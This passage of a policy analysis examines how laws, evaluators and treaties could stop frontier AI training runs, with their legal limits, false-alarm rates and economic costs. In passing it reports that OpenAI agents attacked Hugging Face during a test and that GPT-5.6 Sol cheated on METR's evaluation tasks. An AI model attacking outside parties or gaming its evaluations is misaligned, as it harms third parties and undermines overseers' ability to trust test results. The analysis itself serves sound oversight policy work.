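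ARI also proposes another way to stop such a run. Each developer's safety framework would have to include the conditions for stopping and meet federal standards. If people disagreed about whether a precaution was adequate, ARI thinks development or deployment should halt until the dispute was resolved. This rule could stop many more runs than the emergency power, and it favours caution when the evidence is unclear. But ARI doesn't specify who could raise a dispute or how long the halt could last. If one examiner's doubts were enough, the developer would need a deadline and a right of appeal too.

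### Government review before release

Representative Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. The bill would make the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, responsible for reviewing models. Developers would have to give the NSA access to a model before its first release and before deploying a substantially modified version, along with information about its training, safety tests and planned use. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to check whether the model could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deployment, MeriTalk reported.

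Rep. Josh Gottheimer wants the government to tell developers "This is OK" or "Make these changes" before their models get out "into the wild", according to CBS News' *N.J. Rep. Josh Gottheimer calls for artificial intelligence guardrails with bipartisan bill*. By then, the main training run is over. The NSA might recommend changes that require more training, but as MeriTalk describes the bill, the agency could not refuse or interrupt the original run.

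Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). After an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to use it, starting with a slowdown if that was enough. Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day.

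But the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and it excludes incidents during structured testing, as Broadband Breakfast points out. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from inside a test, and one of the models was unreleased. The bill might therefore not have applied to that attack, although its sponsors cite the attack as a reason for the bill.

Without a dedicated law, the government has already used other powers. Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, reports that in June the Department of Commerce sent Anthropic a letter requiring export licences for its Mythos and Fable models, after researchers found ways around their safeguards. Lieu's office says the department "had to awkwardly use an export law to shut down those systems". LawAI, a legal research group, was apparently referring to the same episode when it criticised a heavy-handed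 response that relied on ad hoc powers and gave the company no due process.

Export law is poorly suited to stopping a training run because it controls where a model goes, and a company can train one domestically without exporting anything. ARI also complains that the administration regularly prevents releases "based on unspecified criteria". Developers can't prepare for such decisions, and outsiders can't tell whether a release was blocked because of danger or politics.

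### A treaty that could pause development

Scholefield and colleagues propose a "conditional AI safety treaty". Public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute would test models above a compute threshold during development, at intervals those bodies had approved. Private auditors could check developers' security and management. The treaty would ideally cover military and government models as well as commercial ones, and would need both the United States and China as members.

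Although the paper's abstract gives the institutes authority to pause development, its detailed provisions make the member states responsible for enforcing a pause. The UK institute could therefore find a model unacceptably dangerous, but Parliament would still have to give somebody the power to stop its development.

The burden of proof is also unclear. Under the proposal, an institute should be "convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which suggests the developer has to persuade it. But states have to pause development only if an institute determines that the risk is unacceptable. If the tests were inconclusive, as with GPT-5.6 Sol, the institute might be neither convinced that the model was safe nor able to determine that it was dangerous. The treaty would need to specify whether training could continue in the meantime.

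Countries would also have to trust one another's test results, because testing that requires deep access and security clearance may be possible only in the developer's home country. An American institute would then decide whether an American company's lead over China was too dangerous to keep, and it would be tempted to be lenient. A Chinese institute would face the same temptation with a Chinese company. Inspectors could check how many chips each country was using more easily than whether its institute had been too lenient.

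Earlier treaty proposals set much lower thresholds than most laws. Scholefield and colleagues list several between 10^21 and 10^25 FLOP. At the chip speed and rental price used earlier, a run of 10^21 FLOP would cost about $1,400. An institute could not test every model above that threshold, and a government would struggle even to find them all.

### Whether a private evaluator could hold the power

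A developer can give an evaluator a veto by contract. Anthropic could promise not to start a run without METR's consent, and METR could sue if Anthropic broke the promise. In the United States, the constitutional problem arises when a law gives a private body power over companies that have not agreed to it.

The leading case on giving regulatory power to private parties is *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936). A 1935 act had let the producers of more than two-thirds of the country's coal, together with representatives of most miners, set maximum working hours for the whole industry. The Supreme Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because it gave power to private people whose interests might conflict with those of the companies they regulated. Congress then let boards of coal producers propose minimum prices, which a government commission could approve, reject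 or change. The Court upheld this arrangement in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940).

The Court relied on the same distinction in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) collects money from telephone companies to subsidise services, including those in poor and rural areas. A private nonprofit estimates how much the subsidies will cost. By six votes to three, the Court upheld the system, partly because the nonprofit gives advice and the FCC makes the decisions. Under the FCC's rules, the estimates take effect if the FCC does nothing for 14 days.

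It would be legally risky for Congress to copy this by letting an evaluator's halt stand unless an official objected. Estimating the cost of subsidies is mostly accounting, while deciding that a run is too dangerous requires a judgement that could cost the company a great deal before any official reviewed it.

A federal appeals court considered a closer parallel in *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024). FINRA, a private body that regulates American stockbrokers, wanted to expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court thought the firm would probably succeed in showing that this was unconstitutional, and barred FINRA from expelling it until the SEC had a chance to review the decision. Expulsion would have ended the firm's business, so a later review might have come too late.

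Compulsory certificates are harder to classify. US workplace rules require a government-recognised private laboratory to approve certain electrical equipment. In Europe, private bodies can refuse the certificates that many medical devices need. These arrangements work partly because a manufacturer can usually go to another certifier. There are few AI evaluators, so one refusal might amount to a ban. A US law would be safer if the developer could appeal a refusal to an agency that examined the evidence afresh.

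Usually, the evaluator makes findings and an agency or court decides what to do about them. The FRONTIER Act's emergency powers work this way. The Act's June draft let an attorney general go to court if a verifier found a product too dangerous to release, according to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*.

The agency's decision is genuine only if its staff have the full evidence, the skill to check it and the freedom to disagree. ARI would have government examiners keep doing some of the work on every type of risk, so that they could reproduce a private verifier's results. ARI would never let a private body make the final judgement on whether a developer's safety framework was adequate. The US testing centre could not do all this on $10 million a year.

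There is also a practical reason not to give evaluators the power to stop a run. The decision may require weighing military needs, the medical research that would be lost, and what a rival country will do. Staff at an evaluator such as METR have no special knowledge of these things, and voters can't remove them if they choose badly.

### How often an alarm would be false

Whoever makes the decision will sometimes stop a safe run. Suppose 5% of large training runs are dangerous, and a test catches 80% of these but wrongly flags 10% of safe runs. These figures are invented. Out of 1,000 runs, the results would be:

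| | Dangerous | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 flagged runs, about 30%, are dangerous. The test classifies nearly 90% of all runs correctly, yet an official who permanently stopped every flagged run would be wrong about 70% of the time, because safe runs far outnumber dangerous ones and so produce most of the flags. If only 1% of runs were dangerous, about 7.5% of flagged runs would be dangerous.

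The flag raises the chance of danger from 5% to 30%, which is a good reason to hold the run briefly and look again. Suppose a second team reviews the 135 flagged runs with a different, equally accurate method whose mistakes are unrelated to the first team's. It would flag 32 of the 40 dangerous runs and 9 or 10 of the 95 safe ones. About 77% of the runs flagged twice would be dangerous, which is a much better basis for a long stop. But the review would also release eight dangerous runs that the first test had caught.

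The second team must therefore do more than repeat the first test. If it repeated half of the first team's false alarms, and was as accurate as before on the rest, only about 38% of the runs that both teams flagged would be dangerous. A second team that gave GPT-5.6 Sol the same tasks as METR and scored them the same way would have run into the same problem with cheating. It would have learned more from monitoring records, the model's internals or new tasks.

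Sometimes the possible harm is bad enough to justify a long stop without waiting for the review. In simple terms, stopping is worthwhile if

p × H > D

where p is the probability that the run is dangerous, H is the expected harm that stopping would prevent if it is, and D is the cost of the delay. Suppose a six-month stop costs $1 billion. At p = 30%, H has to exceed about $3.3 billion.

Suppose a dangerous run would have a 5% chance of causing a disaster that killed 10,000 people. If we value that loss at $130 billion, as in the earlier example, H is $6.5 billion, and stopping would be right even though the run is probably safe. If the worst likely outcome were a $500 million cyberattack, a six-month stop would not be justified, though a short hold might be.

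Real officials would not know these probabilities. With 20 large runs a year, the invented rates would produce about one dangerous run and two false alarms each year, and the test would miss a dangerous run about once every five years. Officials would need decades to find out whether the rates were right. A law could avoid depending on the rates by allowing a short hold whenever a qualified evaluator reported a specific way the run could lead to mass harm. A different team would have to review the evidence before anyone could extend the hold.

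The hold should restrict internal use as well as training. If the latest checkpoint is already dangerous, stopping training won't remove the danger. Staff should be able to test the checkpoint in isolation, and the developer should have to preserve the checkpoints and records that reviewers will need.

### Deadlines and appeals

A review deadline is useful only if the law specifies what happens when the government misses it. Under Gottheimer's bill, a developer may deploy its model if the government does not finish its review on time. This protects companies from endless delay, but a short-staffed agency would end up approving models it had not examined. Under a permit law with no such rule, the same staff shortage would block every run.

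A temporary hold should end by default unless the government makes its case. The time limit should pause, though, while the developer is withholding records that reviewers need, or the developer could delay until the hold expired. ARI's 72-hour limit would usually be too short for a full investigation, since METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices on the July attack alone. But under ARI's plan the government would need only enough evidence to file its request, so the longer limit on the court's decision would matter more.

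Amuse on X, a conservative newsletter, argues that a small developer may not survive even if it wins an appeal, because its investors and engineers leave before the case ends. It calls for early review of any decision to halt development, and for written reasons when an assessor rejects a developer. Few small companies can afford a run above 10^26 FLOP, but some start-ups can. Even a large company needs to know why it was rejected to fix the problem.

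Giving those reasons can be awkward, because a developer that learned exactly which questions its model had failed could train the model to pass them. A judge could let an independent expert see the full test and give the company a summary detailed enough to respond to. Federal judges can already appoint their own experts, which would help in disputes about scoring or activations that few judges could assess alone.

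An official may also ignore a sound warning. The Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that courts generally can't review an agency's decision not to take enforcement action, so there is usually no appeal. A law on training runs could at least require the official to answer an evaluator's warning in writing within a few days and send Congress a copy. This would not force the official to act, but it would leave a record of who knew about the danger and why they let the run continue.

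### Runs moved abroad

A company that expected a stop order might try to finish its run in another country. The model would be easy to move. At two bytes per parameter, a model the size of Meta's largest Llama 3.1 takes up about 810 gigabytes, which a connection of 10 gigabits a second could send in about 11 minutes. The files needed to resume training, called a checkpoint, are several times larger but could still be sent within a couple of hours. A stop order should therefore ban transfers of checkpoints from the moment it takes effect.

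An order to stop a training run should also cover the company's affiliates and work abroad. Congress would have to provide for this clearly, because American courts otherwise presume that a federal law applies only inside the country. Such an order would be effective against a company whose managers, staff and main customers remained in the United States, but much less effective against a foreign developer.

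Chips are harder to move than files, and Belfield suggests that governments let developers gather large numbers of advanced chips only if the developers accept oversight. Countries without an approved system of regulation would be unable to import them. He notes that many steps in the chip supply chain depend on one to three companies, whereas the goods covered by nuclear export controls have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each. But he accepts that this leverage would weaken if better algorithms reduced the need for chips or developers learned to spread training across many sites.

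A developer could also rent chips. *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026), from Rep. Josh Gottheimer's office, warns that China can get around American export controls by renting restricted chips through US cloud companies. A stop order would also need to bar cloud providers from continuing the run for the same customer under another name. A 2024 bill in the U.S. Congress would have made such an order easier to coordinate by giving a single AI Safety Review Office oversight of frontier models, advanced chips and cloud computing.

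Finding a secret run would be difficult but possible. At full power, 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips draw about 70 megawatts, before cooling. Satellite images and electricity records could reveal a site that large, though not what the chips were doing.

Belfield describes a possible check in which an auditor sends a cryptographic challenge to randomly chosen chips. If a chip doesn't reply in time, it may be busy with an undeclared run. Suppose a fifth of the chips at a site were secretly training a model and the challenge worked perfectly. Testing 20 chips would catch at least one of them with probability

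1 − 0.8^20 ≈ 99%

The auditor would also need a reliable list of the chips and the work declared for them. Otherwise, the company could hide some chips and misreport what the rest were doing.

Scholefield and colleagues propose routine inspections and challenge inspections, which a country can demand when it suspects another of cheating. The Chemical Weapons Convention has allowed challenge inspections since 1997, but no country requested one in the first 25 years. Accusing another government is politically risky, so a treaty on training runs should rely mainly on routine inspections, which don't require an accusation.

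Countries outside the treaty would need another reason to cooperate. Scholefield and colleagues review a proposal by Robert Trager and colleagues for an international body that would certify each country's AI regulation. Certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. If the United States, China and the European Union all took part, a developer that moved its training run to an uncertified country would find it hard to sell the finished model in the largest markets. This would not deter a developer that wanted the model only for its own use.

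## What oversight costs in speed, money and competition

Legal checks on training would cost developers money and slow them down even if officials never stopped a run. Critics also expect the checks to keep new companies out of the market and help China catch up. Each effect needs its own estimate, because a rule that costs little to follow can still cause long delays.

### Reports, staff and assessors

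The nearest thing to an official estimate of compliance costs comes from a rule the US Department of Commerce proposed in 2024, which would have required quarterly reports on large training runs. The department expected the reporting to take 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies, or about 333 hours each if all 15 had to report. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, reports that the US Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups objected that this was far too low. The chief executive of a payments company put the annual cost at $570,000 to $815,500.

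Rinehart also asked three chatbots to act as a compliance officer. They estimated that the same rule would take 280 to 1,140 hours in the first year. He used the same method on New York's RAISE Act in AEI's *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* and got 1,070 to 2,810 hours, roughly the work of one full-time employee. Chatbot estimates are weak evidence, and Rinehart himself calls such estimates "heroic". Official estimates are not much more reliable. He cites a review by Congress's auditors that found one agency had underestimated a paperwork burden by as much as $270 million, while another estimate was more than 12 million hours too high.

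Even the highest of these figures is small for a frontier developer. At Rinehart's top market rate of $395 an hour, 2,810 hours would cost about $1.1 million. That would add 0.02% to the roughly $4.7 billion a year that Larch, the invented chatbot company, spends on AI.

European estimates are much higher in percentage terms. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites estimates that complying with the AI Act could cost as much as €400,000, or increase development costs by as much as 17%, for some AI systems. These figures don't transfer to frontier training. Seventeen per cent of Larch's spending would be about $800 million a year, but most of that spending goes on things like chips and electricity, which need no extra paperwork.

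Outside assessment costs more than reporting. The 0.5% levy considered earlier would raise about $17 million a year from a company that had just reached the FRONTIER Act's top spending tier, which is 0.4% of Larch's AI budget. How many companies pay depends on how the law is drafted. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the June draft would have required every large frontier developer to have a licensed verifier carry out audits and assessments twice a year. The July bill keeps that duty only for very large developers.

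### A 30-day hold

Delay can cost far more than paperwork. Suppose a regulator holds a run for 30 days and 100,000 chips stand idle. At the rental price of $2 a chip-hour used earlier, the cost is

100,000 chips × 24 hours × 30 days × $2 = $144 million

Two dollars an hour is now a somewhat low price for renting an Nvidia H100. One-year contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. Chips rented at short notice cost more. Narahari (2026), writing for a company that rents out chips, cites a market median of about $3.39 in *H100 Rental Price in September 2026*, and IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025) lists Amazon's prepaid rate at $5.97.

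But a developer would not leave 100,000 chips idle for a month if it could help it. SemiAnalysis reported that short-notice capacity had sold out, so the chips would have other uses, such as answering customers' questions or running smaller experiments. If other work recovers a share r of their value, the cost becomes

chips × hours × price × (1 − r)

| Price per chip-hour | All chips idle | Other work recovers 80% |
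|---|---|---|
| $2.00 (assumed) | $144 million | $29 million |
| $2.35 (one-year contract) | $169 million | $34 million |
| $3.39 (short-notice median) | $244 million | $49 million |
| $5.97 (Amazon, prepaid) | $430 million | $86 million |

The 80% figure is a guess. It would be too high if the order also restricted internal use, or if the chips were in a sealed environment that staff could not quickly use for other work. OpenAI did continue smaller runs in August while its largest reinforcement learning run was on hold.

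The developer also loses sales. If a new model would bring Larch an extra $600 million a year, a month's delay costs it about $50 million in revenue, or more if customers sign long contracts with a competitor in the meantime. Developers sometimes accept such losses. Anthropic has postponed its next pre-training run by at least six weeks, which is longer than this hold.

Epoch AI estimated in May that open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters for anyone to download, were roughly four months behind the leaders. A 30-day hold would use up about a quarter of that lead. If a leading developer had three holds a year, each delaying its whole programme, open-weight developers who kept their pace would catch up in about 16 months. They would take longer if reviewers worked while the leading developer prepared its next run, because then not every hold would delay the whole programme.

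### Why large developers might welcome audits

Economists have long suspected that established companies favour rules that hurt smaller rivals more. A fixed cost of $17 million is under 0.6% of Larch's yearly revenue of $3 billion, but would be 85% for a start-up with yearly revenue of $20 million. Delay can hurt the start-up even more if it has only one model to sell.

Amuse on X applies this argument to the FRONTIER Act. It cites a Cato Institute paper by Joshua Levine that treats audits as a natural place for regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control its own regulator. Vice President JD Vance has said he is uneasy that frontier companies themselves are asking for rules. The Townhall opinion article *Trump Smashes the 'Paced' Frontier AI Race* (2026) argues that a slowdown would prop up a "duopoly" of OpenAI and Anthropic.

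Size exemptions change the result considerably. The FRONTIER Act's financial tests count revenue and AI spending over 36 months, not one year. Over that period Larch has $9 billion in revenue and $14 billion in AI spending, so it would have to pay for a licensed verifier. The start-up, with $60 million in revenue, would not, but it would need an annual audit if it had spent at least $1 billion on AI over the same period. At that level of spending, a $2 million audit would cost 10% of its yearly revenue but only about 0.6% of its yearly AI spending, which is the fairer comparison for a company funded by investors. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) argues that cost and compute thresholds can focus oversight on the most advanced developers without burdening smaller ones.

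So the fixed-cost argument is fairly weak against the FRONTIER Act's fees, but the Act could still hurt exempt companies. Their corporate customers might insist on a verifier's report even though the law doesn't. Amuse on X warns that rules based on the leading companies' practices could make their methods the only acceptable ones. This is plausible because OpenAI and Anthropic have worked closely with the evaluators who would help write the standards. A newcomer that trained models in an unusual way might have to spend months explaining why a standard test didn't fit.

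An agreement among AI companies to slow down raises a more serious competition problem than audits do. Townhall reports that Dario Amodei wants a "narrow" exemption from antitrust law so that the leading companies can coordinate limits on the pace of progress. An auditor checks each company separately, but competitors that agree to slow down are doing something close to what antitrust law exists to prevent. A deal to cap training computation at present levels, for example, would let the leaders keep their positions by agreement. A regulator that set the limit and applied it to everyone would remove some of this danger, though the leaders would presumably lobby over where to set it.

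### Waiting for a verifier

Large developers could also gain from a shortage of verifiers, because they can pay to keep one on retainer.

METR took about 11 weeks to assess research at Anthropic. At that pace, one team could do about four such reviews a year, and three teams could do 12. If five companies each needed a report every six months, three teams could just manage the 10 reviews due each year. If the law covered ten companies, 20 reviews would be due, and eight would be unfinished at the end of the first year. Clearing that backlog would take another eight months, during which more reviews would come due.

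How much a queue for evaluators matters depends on what their reports are for. Under the FRONTIER Act, a training run can go ahead without a report, so a queue mainly means that officials get stale information. Under a permit law, the same queue would stop runs that nobody had found any fault with.

Amuse on X suggests publishing waiting times, letting evaluators with new methods qualify, and allowing developers to take valid evidence from one verifier to another. The last idea would save much repeated work, but a new verifier should still recheck a sample of the evidence, or verifiers could rely on a careless assessment for years. The bill's annual study of the verifier market could report a shortage but not fix it.

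Supporters expect private verifiers to ease the shortage. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* praises the bill for drawing on the private sector's expertise and greater capacity. They may be right in the long run, because steady demand should attract new organisations, but those organisations would need to hire the same people frontier developers are already competing for.

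The government could be a bottleneck too. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a forum post, lists the many duties of the new Under Secretary for AI Security and notes that all the required regulations are due within 180 days. If the office fell behind on licences, no verifier could start work.

### What happened with drugs and reactors

Medicines offer the longest record of what prior approval does to an industry. Since 1938 American companies have had to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug is safe before selling it. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly abroad, Congress also required companies to prove that a new drug works. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had kept thalidomide off the American market by repeatedly asking for better evidence.

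Sam Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) found that the number of new drugs introduced each year fell by more than half after the 1962 law, with little sign that the new ones worked better on average. The law was not the only cause. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978), by Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, found that research also became less productive in Britain in the 1960s, but that the American decline was considerably steeper, and attributed part of the difference to regulation.

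The FDA's experience after 1992 is more useful to anyone designing an AI law. That year Congress let the agency charge companies fees, which paid for more reviewers, and the agency agreed to deadlines. Philipson and colleagues estimated in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008) that the faster approvals saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn as unsafe led to the loss of at most 56,000. But Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, though FDA staff disputed their data.

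People who oppose licensing AI often point to nuclear power, because American reactors became very expensive and companies almost stopped ordering them. Regulation was part of the reason. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) traced over half of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" factors such as supervising labour. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, only partly because of safety rules. At Vogtle in Georgia, the regulator took nearly four years to license two new reactors, and the first entered service more than 11 years after that. Regulation's effect on safety is hard to isolate, and any coal plant that ran in place of an unbuilt reactor also did harm through its smoke.

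Nuclear safety and drug testing are not close models for AI. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, points out that nuclear risk assessment focuses on a limited set of events that could damage the reactor core, and that drug trials measure effects on health indicators chosen in advance. The risks from AI are broader and vaguer, and some of the worst involve systems that don't exist yet. He thinks mature risk management could take decades to develop, and finds it unrealistic either to stop AI development until then or to leave it unregulated. He wants companies to adopt imperfect safety practices early and revise them often, and policymakers to encourage this.

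A month's delay also matters more for a frontier model than for a drug. A drug can sell under patent for a decade, while a frontier model may have only a few months before competitors match it. A developer can change a model the week after its review, but an approved drug stays the same molecule. The FDA's lesson about capacity does carry over to AI, since the agency became faster when it had the money to hire reviewers.

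### The lead over China

In June, David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, estimated the American lead over China at six to nine months and warned that overregulation could erase it, according to Moriarty (2026), in *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. By that estimate, a 30-day hold would shorten the lead by between a ninth and a sixth if Chinese developers didn't slow down.

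If American AI companies slowed down, Chinese developers might well slow down too. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that much of China's progress depends on what American companies do first. Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models, copy methods that have already worked, and buy training data more cheaply a few months later. ChinaTalk calls this drafting, after the way cyclists save energy by riding behind one another. It estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States today and would be 13 to 14 months behind without drafting.

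The calculation behind this comes from the Institute for Progress, a think tank. American laboratories have roughly 16 times as much computation as Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months, and distillation wins back about 6.5 of those. If every doubling of the ratio R is worth the same amount of time, then since 16 is four doublings,

lead without distillation = 13 × log₂(R) / 4 months

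This crude formula gives a rough idea of how much computation American developers could give up and still lead. If they used half as much, R would fall to 8 and the lead without distillation to 9.75 months. Subtracting the 6.5 months leaves a little over three. The lead would disappear if they gave up three quarters of their computation. ChinaTalk makes a similar, qualitative argument that limits on computation would eliminate a chunk of the lead but probably not all of it.

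It is more optimistic about holding finished models back from release, because Chinese developers would then have to wait longer for something to copy. If American companies succeed in blocking distillation, holding models back would slow Chinese developers less, but those developers would also find it harder to keep up. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its defences have cut the data that distillers harvest by 90% to 99%, though it expects attackers to find ways round them. Coding is especially hard to protect, because customers have to see what the model does to their code.

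The November rule on renting restricted chips abroad also affects the gap, because overseas data centres supply about 30% of Chinese companies' AI computation, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said "It sets everyone back in China". By the formula above, losing that 30% would add about 1.7 months to the American lead, more than one 30-day hold would subtract. Chinese companies will probably recover some of the lost computation through licences and Chinese-made chips.

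The American lead is therefore a better argument against long or repeated stops than against a month's review. Another problem, whichever country is ahead, is that stopping a run may only delay the danger. If a Chinese developer would build the same dangerous model six months later, stopping the American run gives defenders six months to prepare, and an official weighing the harm prevented should count only the benefit of that delay.

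### What the companies and the White House say

The Trump administration has opposed even light AI regulation. In February the White House told a Utah legislator it was "categorically opposed" to a state bill on frontier AI and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill, which later died in the state senate, would mainly have required safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protections. In September Vance was softer, saying the administration wanted to "regulate smartly".

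Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that "America must win the global AI competition" (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). Two days earlier, in a statement to House members, *‘I take full responsibility’*, he conceded that policies on China and open models involve "real risks and difficult trade-offs". Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang Says US ‘Absolutely Must’ Work With China* reported that he has also called AI "powerful and potentially dangerous" while arguing against overly restrictive rules. A slowdown would reduce demand for the chips Nvidia sells.

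Huang is also the most prominent advocate of open models. He told the senators that open models help researchers examine AI and improve its safety. He says the freedom to build should not be "limited to a handful of companies", but he wants "rigorous evaluation and appropriate safeguards" for both open and closed models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang’s five-page statement sheds light on Nvidia’s next steps*. Open-weight models already account for more than a third of businesses' AI use, measured in tokens, according to Townhall.

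Users who have an open model's parameters can strip its safeguards, and no order can recall the copies. A strict verifier might therefore reject an open model but accept a closed one with the same abilities. That would be reasonable if the abilities were dangerous enough, but American businesses that wanted an open model might then choose a Chinese one that no American verifier had examined.

Sam Altman agreed with Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. OpenAI's Chris Lehane wants federal rules aimed at "the handful of well-resourced laboratories developing the most capable systems", and says that a serious framework "should reduce, not increase, the concentration of power", in a statement quoted by Amuse on X. Anthropic and OpenAI might gain from rules that smaller rivals struggled to meet, but they would gain much less if the law exempted those rivals, as Lehane's wording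 implies. OpenAI's position on the exemptions when Congress writes the details will be better evidence of its motives than the statement.

### How oversight could pay for itself

A single national law might save developers money. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte presents the FRONTIER Act as a way to prevent "a patchwork of state regulations". *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also describes a federal law as a way to reduce companies' burden, but finds that state and foreign rules already share four main measures. New York has since brought its law closer to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

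A national law saves companies less if the state laws it replaces overlap. AEI's highest estimate for complying with one law is 2,810 hours. Three unrelated state laws would take 8,430 hours, but if four fifths of the work for one law also served for the others, the total would be about 3,900. Replacing all three with a single national law would then save a company about 1,100 hours in its first year, or roughly $440,000 at $395 an hour. Representative Trahan's revision would save less, because it would let stricter state laws stand.

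Outside checks might also win customers. Townhall cites a Pew poll in which 67% of respondents did not trust the government to regulate AI and 60% did not trust the companies. A credible independent assessor might reassure some of these respondents, or at least the banks and hospitals that have to justify what they buy. This is a guess, since the poll didn't ask whether an audit would change anyone's mind.

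The strongest commercial argument for oversight is that it could prevent incidents that would force a company to stop anyway. OpenAI's pauses of 14 and 11 days would have cost a total of $120 million if each had left 100,000 chips idle at $2 per chip per hour. A $17 million assessment would pay for itself if it reduced the yearly chance of such losses by about 14 percentage points. The real pauses may have cost less, because some of the chips probably did other work, but the estimate excludes lawsuits and damage to outsiders such as Hugging Face.

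### Costs that depend on the drafting

The cost of delay depends largely on whether every run has to wait or only the suspicious ones. A 30-day review before each large run would cost up to $144 million per run. If a test wrongly flags 10% of safe runs, the invented rate used earlier, holding only flagged runs for 30 days would cost an average of up to $14.4 million per safe run. But dangerous runs that the test missed would go ahead without delay.

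A law could let a company keep training while a verifier's review is unfinished, unless the verifier has reported a specific danger. A levy set as a percentage of spending costs a small developer less than a flat fee, and public money could pay for a newcomer's first assessment. Deadlines limit delay, but the FDA's experience suggests combining them with more review staff.

Officials with any power to stop training runs will sometimes stop a safe one, and a court can't give back the lost month. Investors will allow for this risk when they decide whether to fund a developer, even if no order is ever issued. A law could make the government compensate a company whose run it stopped without good grounds, but officials who might have to find $144 million in compensation for each mistake could hesitate too long over a real danger.
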